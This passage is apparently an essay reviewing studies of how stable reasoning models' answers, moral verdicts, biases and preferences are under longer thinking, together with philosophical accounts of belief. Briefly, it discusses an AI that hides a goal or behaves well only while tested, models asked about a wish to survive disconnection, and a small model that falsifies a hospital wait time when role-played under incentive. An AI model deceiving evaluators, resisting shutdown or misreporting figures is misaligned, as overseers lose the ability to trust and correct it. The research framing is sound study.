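In the model, scatter alone can produce a rise and fall, but it explains the early gain poorly. Scatter helps only on questions where a reasoning model's usual answer is wrong, and it does harm on the rest. The smallest model initially got 17.8 percent of answers wrong. To gain 5.1 points, it had to correct more than a quarter of those errors, even if it lost no right answers. Random scatter is unlikely to do that on problems where the answer can be any number. Consistent drift towards the right answer is a much better explanation for at least most of the gain.

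To test the account, the experimenters sampled several answers after each added "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero if the samples are all the same and grows as they vary more. On grade-school maths, entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0, while accuracy fell from 83.2 to 78.3 percent.

An accuracy of 78 percent and an entropy of 3.0 are very hard to reconcile if entropy describes which answer the model gives. The wrong answers to a typical question would have to be spread evenly over about 90,000 different values (or about 1,300, if the paper measures entropy in bits). The entropy figure presumably also includes differences in wording, which may well grow when a model has to keep writing after it has finished. The samples also all continue from the same trace, so they don't show how much whole runs would differ, which is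 what Hägele and colleagues measured.

Accuracy does eventually fall as thinking gets longer, and scatter may be part of the reason. But after 15,000 tokens of rechecking its answer, a model could also consistently reach the same wrong one. Counting how often each final answer occurred would distinguish scatter from drift.

The paper's remedy is to use the same number of tokens for many separate runs and take a majority vote. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, this raised the smallest model's accuracy on grade-school maths by about 10 points over a single normal run, while extending one run with "Wait" lowered it by about 12. Voting can help only where the right answer is already the most common one, so more than half of the model's original errors on this test were scatter, which a rerun would often have fixed.

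### From scattered errors to missing goals

Hägele and colleagues argue that if the errors of capable models are mostly scattered, future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Most critics object to this inference about AI risk. In February 2026, days after the paper appeared, RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that it switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence above 0.99, but it would hardly ever fail. The scatter in its rare errors would be no reason to think that it lacks a stable goal.

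Two of the paper's authors replied in the comments under the post. One agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The current version of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls what it measures "error-incoherence", though the abstract on the conference website still calls it "incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

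The other author apologized for the blog post but defended the paper. This author argued that companies train models to make fewer errors, but that this training does little to control whether the remaining errors are consistent or scattered, so it is worth measuring which kind remains. If an AI secretly pursued its own goal, its errors would appear as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. If a model's bad behavior varies between runs and over time, its effects are less likely to accumulate.

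One commenter supported the inference by arguing that a highly capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it can identify the action that best serves that goal. One game-playing agent, for example, learned to run to the right instead of going after a coin. On this argument, scattered failures are at least weak evidence that a system is not of this kind. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy sometimes requires randomness. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors follows a single fixed policy, yet its choices in any two games differ two thirds of the time.

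The defense works only for tasks on which a goal would favor a particular answer, and GPQA isn't one of them. A chess player who blunders in a different way every game still wants to win, and a model that gives three different answers to a chemistry question may just not know the chemistry. A consistent error doesn't require a goal either, since a misconception also produces one. RobertM adds that a deceptive AI would behave well while being tested. Its errors on the test would then be honest mistakes, which could be as scattered as any others.

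The safety questions are more relevant to whether a model's attitudes are stable, because a model with a firm wish to survive should either always express it or always hide it. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every sample. But Hägele and colleagues chose that question because its variance was among the highest in the set, and their overview of the multiple-choice safety results omits question sets with no noticeable trend.

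Even on questions like these, scatter can have causes other than unstable judgments. Graham and colleagues name two, ambiguity and indifference. A model may read an unclear question differently from run to run, or it may have no preference and pick an option only because it has to. In a study they cite, researchers added a neutral option to forced choices between the lives of people from different countries, and GPT-4o picked it in every comparison.

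To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obvious right response, and let the models answer in their own words. They sampled each model 20 times per question and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, where 1 is perfect consistency. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 and gave five incompatible descriptions of who it was. This suggests that part of the scatter in other studies comes from the questions. But three of the standard models ran at low reasoning effort and the rest without reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether answers to these questions stay as steady when models think for a long time.

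## Moral, value and risk judgments with more or less thinking

Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so a change of verdict can't be classed as a positive or negative flip, and error-incoherence can't be calculated. Researchers can still count how often a model's verdict changes and how often the model gives a different reason for it. They can also test whether the verdict depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and whether it stays the same when they ask for the judgment in a different way. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that has no view of the question and always picks the first option will give the same answer every time until the options are reordered.

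### Steady answers and steady views

A single answer per question can make two very different models look alike. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask what to deal with first in scenes such as one where a Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water and an e-reader falls in beside it. The dog is in no danger, but the water is damaging the e-reader. None of the four human raters put the person or animal first in any of the 285 scenes. At its lowest thinking setting, GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first at least once in four tries on 34.7 percent of scenes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on 35.8 percent.

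Sol chose much more consistently than DeepSeek when scenes were repeated. It switched between the two choices on only 7.7 percent of scenes, and on about 77 scenes it put the living creature first whenever it chose. DeepSeek switched on 35.1 percent of scenes and put the living creature first whenever it chose on only about two.

Wording is another problem, and Huang (2026) separates its effects from a model's stance in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The method uses pairs of questions, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", asked about the same course of action. Let p₊ be the chance that the model's answer favors the action when "yes" is the favorable answer, and p₋ the chance when "no" is. Then

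stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1, and pull of the wording = p₊ − p₋.

Suppose a model answers no to "do you approve?" 90 percent of the time and no to "do you oppose?" 80 percent of the time. Then p₊ is 0.1 and p₋ is 0.8, so its stance is −0.1 and the pull is −0.7. The model is nearly neutral about the action but has a strong bias toward answering "no", which someone who asked only the first question would report as a firm moral objection.

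Huang ran tests of this kind on ten models and 20 dilemmas, using 1.35 million calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a pull of −0.91, partly towards the word "no" and partly towards the option printed last. Every model showed some pull of this sort. Asking for more reasoning changed which pulls a model showed but did not generally remove them. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna tended to give the affirmative verdict at every effort level tested, even when neutral labels replaced yes and no.

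The same experiment contains some of the best evidence for stability. Huang had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, using 24 combinations of scale and wording, and calculated a stance between −1 and 1 for each dilemma. Equivalent wordings typically moved that stance by only 0.10 to 0.21. For Claude Opus 5, turning thinking from off to maximum moved it by 0.06. Decisions the models stated in free text also matched the ratings closely (the median correlation was 0.87). Each stance is an average over many calls, so individual answers may still vary. But the results suggest that a model can lean consistently one way on a dilemma even when its yes-or-no answers are inconsistent.

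### Verdicts and the reasons given for them

Madur tested the effect of thinking most directly, by turning it on and checking which verdicts changed. The 100 scenarios include trolley problems, everyday questions of loyalty and fairness, and policy dilemmas such as pandemic triage. Each model answered each scenario three times with thinking off and three times with it on. It also had to label the ethical framework it was using, choosing from six options such as utilitarian (roughly, judging an act by its results) and deontological (roughly, judging it by duties and rights). The table compares the majority answers with thinking off and on.

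| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9% | 15% |

At least 91 percent of the verdicts stayed the same in every model. Claude's result is weak evidence about the effect of long thinking, because its reasoning traces averaged only a sentence or two. Qwen3.5 did think at length, and it kept nearly all its verdicts.

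The single changes in Claude and Gemini could easily be sampling noise, but the eight in DeepSeek and nine in Qwen3.5 probably include some real effects of thinking. Verdicts varied between repeats on zero to seven scenarios per setting. If a model answers yes half the time, a set of three samples will be split 75 percent of the time, and the majorities from two such sets will differ 50 percent of the time. So chance produces, on average, at most two changed majorities for every three split scenarios. If the model answers yes 80 percent of the time, the ratio is closer to two in five. With seven split scenarios at each setting, chance would produce at most about five changes on average, and more likely two or three.

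Even that comparison is less reliable than it seems, because DeepSeek, Qwen3.5 and Gemini ran at temperature zero. At that setting, a model that would answer yes in 60 percent of sampled runs may give the same answer all three times, so three repeats provide little more information than one. Turning thinking on changes the text the model generates, which can change its verdict even if its overall tendency stays the same.

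Three samples per scenario can give a rough estimate across 100 scenarios, but they can't show that any single verdict is firm. A model that answers yes 70 percent of the time will still give three yeses in a row about a third of the time.

Madur concludes that thinking changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. The framework label changed more often in all five models, but it also varied between repeated runs at the same setting, on 4 to 22 scenarios. With 22 unsteady labels, a dozen or more could change by chance. Labels can also change more easily than verdicts because there are six labels and only two verdicts, and the labels may not describe the reasoning well. A simple search for philosophical terms in the traces matched the stated label at least 90 percent of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen3.5, but only 58 percent of the time for GPT-5.5. Only 25 of Claude's traces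 contained any of the terms.

Thinking barely changed how much the models agreed with each other across the full set of scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models without thinking, the average number of pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with thinking. On four of the 79 scenarios where all the models had agreed, one model disagreed after thinking. One would expect both changes from noise, because Madur had sorted the scenarios by how the models answered without thinking.

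The models gave the same verdict to both versions of at least nine out of ten reworded scenarios, with or without thinking. Madur also varied details of the people involved, in ten sets of three scenarios. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in three sets without thinking and one with it, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two such sets to one. Some of those inconsistencies may have been reasonable. In one set, DeepSeek excused shoplifting by an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days but not by a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay, and those cases differ in need as well as social class.

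*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on 1,200 cases and found that their verdicts still depended heavily on how the question was presented, including where the instructions appeared and the order in which they asked for the parts of the response. QwQ-32B changed 26.9 percent of its verdicts after superficial edits, compared with 12.9 to 21.2 percent for the other models, even though its traces contained many second thoughts beginning with "but wait".

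The two results conflict less than they appear to. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 47.6 percent of the changes caused by how the question was asked left the narrator's blame unchanged, so many of them were not full reversals. Madur's dilemmas also include famous ones such as the trolley problem, which all five models have surely read about. A model may give a steady verdict on these because it has learned the usual answer. The stability Madur found is real, but assuming the same for unfamiliar disputes would be risky.

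### Biases that thinking leaves in place

If thinking improves judgment, it should make a model less sensitive to irrelevant features of a question. Kraishan's 30 management vignettes test this for six biases known from human psychology. Each vignette comes with and without the feature that triggers the bias. In an anchoring vignette, for example, the feature is a number that has no bearing on the right estimate but tends to pull people's estimates towards it. The study made 12,350 calls to seven models and scored each bias as

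bias = k × (average choice with the feature − average choice without it) / (number of options − 1),

where k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people typically show. If the average choice on an 11-option scale moves from option 4.0 to option 5.6 after a high anchor, the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16.

Anchoring averaged 0.163 and was positive in every model. The other biases mostly went in the opposite direction to the human bias. Framing, which makes people's choices depend on whether a question describes gains or losses, averaged −0.336. Loss aversion averaged −0.586, although results varied widely across its five vignettes.

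Bias did not reliably shrink as the models used more reasoning tokens. Reasoning models were also no less biased than similar models without thinking. Their bias scores were on average 0.031 further from zero, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a clean test over a range of lengths, because its thinking grew with the requested ceiling. The size of its bias rose by 0.003 for each doubling of thinking tokens, with a standard error of about 0.003. From no thinking to about 600 tokens, this is compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 0.03 to a rise of 0.09. The average size of the bias in the other three families was between 0.24 and 0.30, so a fall of 0.03 would leave most of a typical bias in place. This is fairly good evidence that a few hundred tokens of thinking don't remove these biases. It can't rule out a benefit from much longer thinking, because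 Claude's average thinking length never exceeded about 800 tokens on any vignette.

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the question before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five vignettes that tested for it, and Kraishan contrasts this with extra thinking, which did not. But the average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The study could not have detected an effect that small from extra thinking, so the comparison doesn't show that restating the numbers works better than thinking longer.

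The reversed biases are harder to interpret. Kraishan points out that someone who maximizes expected winnings would also show reversed loss aversion on these choices. If so, a large score there isn't irrational, and there is no reason to expect more thinking to reduce it. Anchoring is more clearly a failure. All seven models shifted towards the irrelevant number, which is a stable disposition but hardly a considered judgment.

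### Values and preferences

A model's preferences can look different in short and long answers. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. They had small models from five families pick one of two actions in each dilemma, and inferred from the choices how each model ranked 301 values such as honesty and privacy. Then they asked each model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments per dilemma, in order of its own priorities, and ranked the values by how early they came up. The rankings from short and long answers correlated only weakly.

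Part of the mismatch surely comes from the method. Choosing an action and listing arguments are different tasks, and a value can come up early in a list because it is easy to write about. This can't be the whole explanation, since rankings from 5 arguments also agreed poorly with rankings made the same way from 10 or 20, though those from 10 and 20 were more alike. But these were not reasoning models, and the extra text was part of the answer, so the study is better evidence that values are hard to infer from a model's writing than that thinking changes them.

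Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did turn thinking on and off, and asked whether preferences hang together. For *Incoherent Values?*, they wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a slightly better state of affairs than the one before. A ladder might run from a deep recession to a mild one. Models then chose between each step and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model picks a moderate recession over some other outcome 60 percent of the time, it should pick a milder recession over that outcome at least as often. Ajayi and colleagues counted how many sets of seven choice rates never fell from one step to the next:

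| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Thinking made five of the six models more consistent, and the gains were large in the GPT-5.4 family. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with thinking was more consistent than the largest without it. But GLM-4.5's consistency fell by almost nine points with thinking.

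The measure is extremely strict, and it rewards decisiveness as well as coherence. A model that picks the ladder statement 95 percent of the time at every step has perfectly consistent preferences, but if its 20 trials were independent, its seven rates would pass the test only about 2 percent of the time, because a single unlucky trial counts as a reversal. A model that picks the statement 100 percent of the time would always pass. The real trials ran at temperature zero and so probably varied less than this, but thinking may still have raised the scores partly by making choices more one-sided. Consistent with this, thinking reduced the share of comparisons in which the choice rate clearly rose along the ladder in all three GPT-5.4 models.

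The failures also look less severe on other measures. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they preferred the better one more than 90 percent of the time, and curves that never fall fitted their choice rates closely. So the models usually distinguish better outcomes from worse ones, and their choices mostly reflect the difference, but their rankings are not precise enough to stay consistent in every comparison with something outside the ladder.

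Another classic test measures the same preference in two ways, by choice and by price. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet set a higher selling price on the unlikely one. A preregistered experiment in 2026 repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, ten samples per question and 25,920 calls, each without memory of the others.

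Let c be the share of runs that choose the safer gamble, and v the share in which it gets the higher price. Pairing choices and prices at random, they conflict with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80 percent of the time but prices it higher only 35 percent of the time, its choices and prices, paired at random, conflict in 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59 percent of pairings. Some of that conflict could come from random variation in both answers. But however the answers are paired, at least 45 percent of pairings, the difference between the two rates, must conflict.

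In the main version of the test, conflicts fell from 48.4 percent at the lowest reasoning settings to 30.7 percent at the highest, and all four models improved. The part that scatter could explain fell by about three quarters, from 14.2 to 3.6 percentage points, but the systematic part fell by only about a fifth, from 34.2 to 27.1 points. Most of the remaining conflicts followed the human pattern of choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher.

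The models' answers to each question became steadier, which is an improvement in one sense. But a customer who asked the same model to choose between two sales leads and then to price them could still get opposite rankings, however carefully the model thought. The models did much better when one gamble was clearly better than the other, so they weren't failing to understand gambles in general.

### Acting on a moral judgment

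A model may also say that an action is wrong and then choose it. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave a model each scenario twice, once asking which option was right for someone else and once casting the model as that person. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, requires an average under 30 minutes. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. When cast as Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

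In about one in five of the scenarios where pressure had affected its actions, OLMo-3 usually took the action it had judged wrong. Without the incentive, it did so in one in ten. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had such a gap, but three other models had none on the full set of scenarios.

To see whether deliberation narrowed the gap, Reblitz-Richardson had the two models reason about what was at stake before acting, with up to 512 tokens. The study also had a good control for length, which many studies of thinking lack. In the control runs, the models had the same number of tokens to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. Compared with these runs, moral reasoning lowered the probability of the wrongful option by 7.7 points in OLMo-3 and 35 points in Llama, so length alone can't explain the difference.

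Deliberation moved the model's choices closer to its own judgments, perhaps partly because the model then reasoned before both. Normally, it reasoned before judging but chose immediately. Reasoning also made wrongful choices less likely when there was no incentive to make them, by 5.2 points in OLMo-3 and 20.8 in Llama, so it seems to make the models more rule-abiding in general.

OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within 512 tokens in only 8 percent of runs, so nearly all its decisions came from traces cut off partway. Reblitz-Richardson let it continue to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios, and its decision stayed the same on 12. That suggests some stability, but with so few scenarios, the true rate of unchanged decisions could be anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. Three of the four changes involved harm to a third party, and those went in both directions. The 512-token runs were not repeated,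 so it is unclear how much of the change was noise.

More deliberation doesn't always bring actions into line with stated values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's responses matched the values it had professed 45.1 percent of the time when it answered quickly and 42.2 percent when it first reasoned step by step. The difference is small, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model in the sense used here. (Neither are OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama, which reasoned because the prompt told them to.)

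Reblitz-Richardson tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 264 scenarios in which following a written approval rule lets someone come to harm. Without reasoning, the model broke the rule to protect that person in 140 of the 258 scenarios with a usable answer. After reasoning, it did so in 65. It switched directly between breaking and obeying the rule in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of those it switched to obeying. Chance would be very unlikely to produce that split, so thinking moved this model consistently towards obeying. In 25 of 31 clear cases, the judgments it made after reasoning also favoured the action it took after reasoning over the one it took without. Its answers after reasoning were therefore fairly consistent with each other, although many people would prefer the action it took without reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson chose to break the rule in nine of ten sample scenarios.

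What the trace contains can matter more than its length. On OLMo-3, adding a sentence naming the moral rule at stake to the control task produced about a third of the effect of full moral reasoning. In further tests on the Labrador-type scenes, Li and colleagues inserted the principle that people or animals come before property into a fixed stretch of reasoning. The share of choices favoring the living creature rose by 19 to 38 percentage points across four models, while factual reminders lowered it by at most 5.2 points. When they neutralized such principles that three Qwen models had written unprompted, the share fell by 10 to 15 points.

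## What would make a model's judgment a stable attitude

When a model answers a question, it makes a judgment in one run. A standing attitude is a belief, value or preference that its holder keeps while doing other things. A person can make the same judgment every time and still lack the matching attitude. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel imagines a professor, Juliet, who has studied the evidence and sincerely affirms that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is surprised when a black student makes a clever remark, and a black job applicant has to do more than a white one to convince her. She always gives the same answer to the question, but she grades and hires as if she believed otherwise.

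Steady answers are therefore not enough for a stable attitude. An invented case can help test whether unsteady answers rule one out. Someone asks a model whether you should tell a friend that the novel she spent six years writing is bad. The model says yes in 90 percent of runs without thinking, 60 percent after 1,000 tokens of thinking and 85 percent after 8,000. In this case, the rates are exact and come from fresh runs in which the model finished thinking before it answered. Two runs with the same thinking budget disagree 18 percent of the time without thinking, 48 percent at 1,000 tokens and about 26 percent at 8,000.

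### Dispositions and excuses

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) treats believing something as being disposed to do, feel and infer the things people associate with that belief. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he will say so when someone asks, go there when he wants a beer, and feel surprised if he finds none. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them Joe has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that he believes it. *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) extends the account to attitudes in general, so it also covers views about what friends owe each other.

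Some lapses, which Schwitzgebel calls excused, don't count against a belief. If Joe is stingy and tells a thirsty guest that he has no beer, he still believes that he has some. Schwitzgebel gives no exact rule for excusing lapses, but excused lapses tend to occur in a narrow range of circumstances and leave the rest of the pattern intact. When lapses turn up in many ordinary situations, the person may be in between believing and not believing, and an accurate description lists what the person does in which conditions. Schwitzgebel compares such people to a computer that is stable except after a print job, which nobody should simply call stable or unstable.

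For language models, Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a reduced notion, belief*, which leaves out the conscious experience that he thinks full belief involves. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025), he suggests that a model might believe* a claim if it consistently affirms the claim, relies on it in other answers, rarely denies it and draws the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions must also stay fairly stable until new evidence turns up. He judged that the models of early 2025 did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5, for example, was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. He thought that models probably did well enough on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

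The answers about the novel resemble the computer's behavior. The model mostly says yes, except after a medium amount of thinking. That exception is hard to excuse because 1,000 tokens is an ordinary length for a moral question. So the model looks like an in-between case, although one question covers only a small part of the relevant behavior. If the model also reviewed manuscripts frankly and advised other people to be frank, the case for a real attitude would be much stronger than it is from the 60 percent alone.

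Moore and Botterill (2023) reject this account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. Its main rival treats a belief as a representation inside the believer, which would be a reason to look for the model's view in its activations. But Schwitzgebel points out that a representation counts as a belief only if it also plays the right role in reasoning and action, and it may do so only partially. So finding a "yes" in the activations would not settle whether the model believes the answer is yes.

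### A pattern with noise in it

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tolerates more unexplained variation. He argues that beliefs are real as long as talk of beliefs picks out a real pattern in what someone does. His example is a picture made of 900 dots. Each row repeats ten black dots and ten white ones, forming five black bars, but random errors spoil some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a rule plus a list of exceptions takes fewer bits, the pattern is real. Someone who doesn't need the exact errors can describe the picture as "bars with 25 percent noise".

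The same test works on the model's answers. Sending 100 yes-or-no answers one by one takes 100 bits. An ideal code that uses the imbalance between yes and no needs about 47 bits when 90 percent of the answers are yes, 61 bits at 85 percent and 97 bits at 60 percent. "It says yes" is therefore a good summary of the model's answers without thinking, but almost useless after 1,000 tokens of thinking.

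Including the thinking budget improves the summary slightly. For 300 answers, 100 from each budget, encoding with only the overall rate of 78 percent yes takes about 226 bits. Encoding with a separate rate for each budget takes about 205 bits, plus roughly 13 to state the two extra percentages. The saving is only 8 bits for one question, but it would be large if the same dip appeared across hundreds of moral questions.

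Dennett also allows for two equally good descriptions of the same person. Two observers might disagree about some important predictions, each be right about equally often, and each dismiss their own misses as noise. He thinks no deeper fact would then show which of them had described the person's real beliefs. On his view, the same would be true of the model if one observer said that it values honesty and sometimes slips, another said that it is torn between honesty and kindness and usually chooses honesty, and both predicted its behavior equally well.

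### Credence that survives new evidence

Leitgeb (2014), in *Lecture 3*, defends a much stricter view about perfectly rational agents, on which belief is stably high credence. "Stably" means that the credence would stay high if the agent learned certain further facts. In one version, with r a threshold of at least one half,

the agent believes X if and only if P(X | Y) > r for every Y that its beliefs leave open,

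where P(X | Y) is its credence in X given Y, and Y has a probability above zero.

A lottery shows why high credence alone is not enough for belief. With 1,000 tickets, an agent should be 99.9 percent sure that ticket 7 will lose. But if it learned that the winner was either ticket 7 or ticket 8, its credence would drop to 50 percent. As long as it leaves that possibility open, it does not believe that ticket 7 will lose. An agent that does believe something can still give up the belief if it learns that something it had ruled out is true. For example, someone who believes they should tell the friend, and has taken for granted that the book has not been printed, may stop believing it on learning that the book has been.

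The rates for the novel question don't show how confident the model is in each run. If 60 percent of runs end in yes, the model might be 60 percent confident of yes in every run, or it might be nearly certain of yes in most runs and nearly certain of no in the rest. Finding out would require asking the model for a probability in every run.

Longer thinking also brings no new evidence about the friend. A perfectly rational agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so thinking alone should not change its credence. Real reasoners discover arguments as they think, so the martingale test allows their credence to move as long as nobody could predict the direction. A fairer version of Leitgeb's standard for them would require an answer to survive the arguments they are likely to encounter. The quick yes often fails this standard, because the first 1,000 tokens of thinking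 often overturn it. The yes after 8,000 tokens has probably survived more objections.

### When to reopen a decision

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is about intentions, which settle a question so that people can plan around the answer. If you have decided to tell the friend on Saturday, you can book a table and turn down another invitation. Reconsidering every hour would waste time and make you hard to rely on, but never reconsidering would be foolish. Bratman judges such cases by whether a person's habits of reconsidering serve them well in the long run. With good habits, you would reconsider if the friend fell ill, but probably not if you only felt nervous.

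Bratman's standard applies within a run, and to an agent that works on one task for hours, but not between fresh runs, because a new run has no memory of an earlier decision to keep or abandon. A model that spends 1,000 tokens weighing honesty against kindness is still deliberating. If it decides to be frank, drafts half of a letter and then reconsiders without having noticed anything new, it does so for no reason. Counting flips would not distinguish these cases.

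| | What has to stay stable | Acceptable changes | The novel question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel | A broad pattern of speech, inference and action | New evidence; lapses with a good excuse | In between, unless other behavior settles it |
| Dennett | Enough regularity to predict behavior | Any, if predictions stay good overall | Clear pattern at 0 and 8,000 tokens, hardly any at 1,000 |
| Leitgeb | High credence under everything the agent leaves open | Learning something it had ruled out | Unknown without credences |
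| Bratman | A decision, once made | Reconsidering when good habits would prompt it | Doesn't apply between runs |

All four philosophers allow a person to change their mind for a good reason. They differ most over changes made without a good reason. Dennett can dismiss quite a few of these as noise, and Schwitzgebel can excuse them if they stay within narrow limits. Leitgeb takes such a change to mean that the agent is not perfectly rational, while Bratman thinks it matters only if it reopens something the agent had settled.

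### Does wavering rule out an attitude?

One could argue that a model whose answers change this much has no view about the novel. At 1,000 tokens, it answers yes only 60 percent of the time, so saying that it believes in telling the friend barely helps predict its answer. This argument seems right for waffles and eggs.

Changing answers are less convincing evidence here that a model lacks a stable attitude. People waver while they deliberate, and a juror who leans towards acquittal at lunch and votes to convict in the evening may have been thinking carefully about the case. Schiller argues in *Phenomenal Dispositions* that someone can believe something without being disposed to judge that it is true. Huang found models that leaned steadily one way on a dilemma even though their yes-or-no answers depended on the wording. The 60 percent figure is a good reason not to say flatly that the model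 believes in telling the friend. To show that the model has no view, a researcher would have to look for a steady lean with other wordings and other tasks and fail to find one.

### A disposition that includes the budget

Another option is to treat the three percentages together as the attitude. The model would then have a stable tendency to say yes at one rate without thinking and at other rates after thinking. This describes the data accurately and does slightly better on Dennett's test than a single rate.

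But this standard makes attitudes far too easy to have. Every model has some rate of saying yes at every thinking budget, so every model would have a stable attitude to every question. A fair die has a stable tendency to land on six a sixth of the time, but it has no attitudes. Its results aren't connected to any inferences or other behavior, and most of Schwitzgebel's conditions concern such connections.

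The percentages also don't show whether a model is unsure or is confident of different answers on different occasions. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, who in some moods sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana and in others sees through his lies. She is quite sure in both moods, so it would be wrong to call her 60 percent confident. The difference is important to people who ask a model for advice, because an unsure model would warn each of them that the question is close, while a model like Geraldine would confidently tell 60 out of 100 to speak up and the other 40 to keep quiet.

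### The answer after enough thinking

Perhaps the answer after 8,000 tokens is the model's real view and the earlier ones are preliminary. People make a similar assumption when they ask a friend to sleep on a decision. For this to be true, the answers must converge, so that past some point further thinking no longer changes them. Three budgets can't show that. Convergence would be plausible if the model answered yes in 86 percent of runs at 16,000 tokens and 84 percent at 32,000. If the rates were 55 and then 80 percent, the answers would still be changing, and 8,000 tokens would be an arbitrary stopping point.

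Answers can also appear to converge because the model isn't using the extra budget, as happened with GPT-5.1 in Kraishan's experiment. Forcing the model to continue isn't a reliable solution, since accuracy on maths eventually falls when researchers keep adding "Wait". We therefore need to define "enough thinking" without referring to the budget or the answer. One possible definition is that the model has raised and dealt with the objections a sensible person would raise.

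Even if the rate of yes answers levels off at 85 percent, the model may not have a single considered answer. Every run might have settled by then, with 15 percent settling on no after equally careful thought. A run's answer would then depend on which arguments it happened to write down early. Researchers could test this by letting the runs continue. The model would have one considered answer if most of the no runs moved to yes and the yes runs stayed there, but two if both groups kept their answers.

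Training could also have given the model a stock answer that it returns to after enough thinking. The answer could still be an attitude, since people learn many of their values from others. But it would be a problem if the model gave the same answer whatever the details of the case.

### People also make up preferences

All of these standards may be too strict, because people would fail them too. Since the gambling experiments of Lichtenstein and Slovic, psychologists have found much evidence that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, so how they are asked affects what they prefer. Few would conclude from this that people have no preferences. Schwitzgebel warns against holding models to too high a standard, since people's own beliefs are far from consistent.

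This is a good argument against demanding perfect consistency, but it doesn't show that the model has a view about the novel. Someone who chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other may have no settled preference between them, though they still clearly prefer more money to less. Similarly, models may have stable attitudes on some questions and none on others.

People also remember what they said. Someone who forms a view on the spot on Monday usually still knows it on Tuesday, may have told a friend, and may feel bound by it, so the view has become a standing attitude. A model normally starts each run with no record of earlier ones, unless the software gives it a memory of past conversations. This also makes the comparison unfair to models, because some of a person's consistency comes from remembering earlier answers. An equivalent test for people would have to erase their memory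 after each of 100 answers, and they might not be much more consistent than the model.

### The model, the run or a voice in the trace

So far, "the model" has meant the trained system that produces all the runs. But each run might have its own view. The 60 percent would then be like a poll in which 60 out of 100 people say yes, which doesn't show that each person is undecided.

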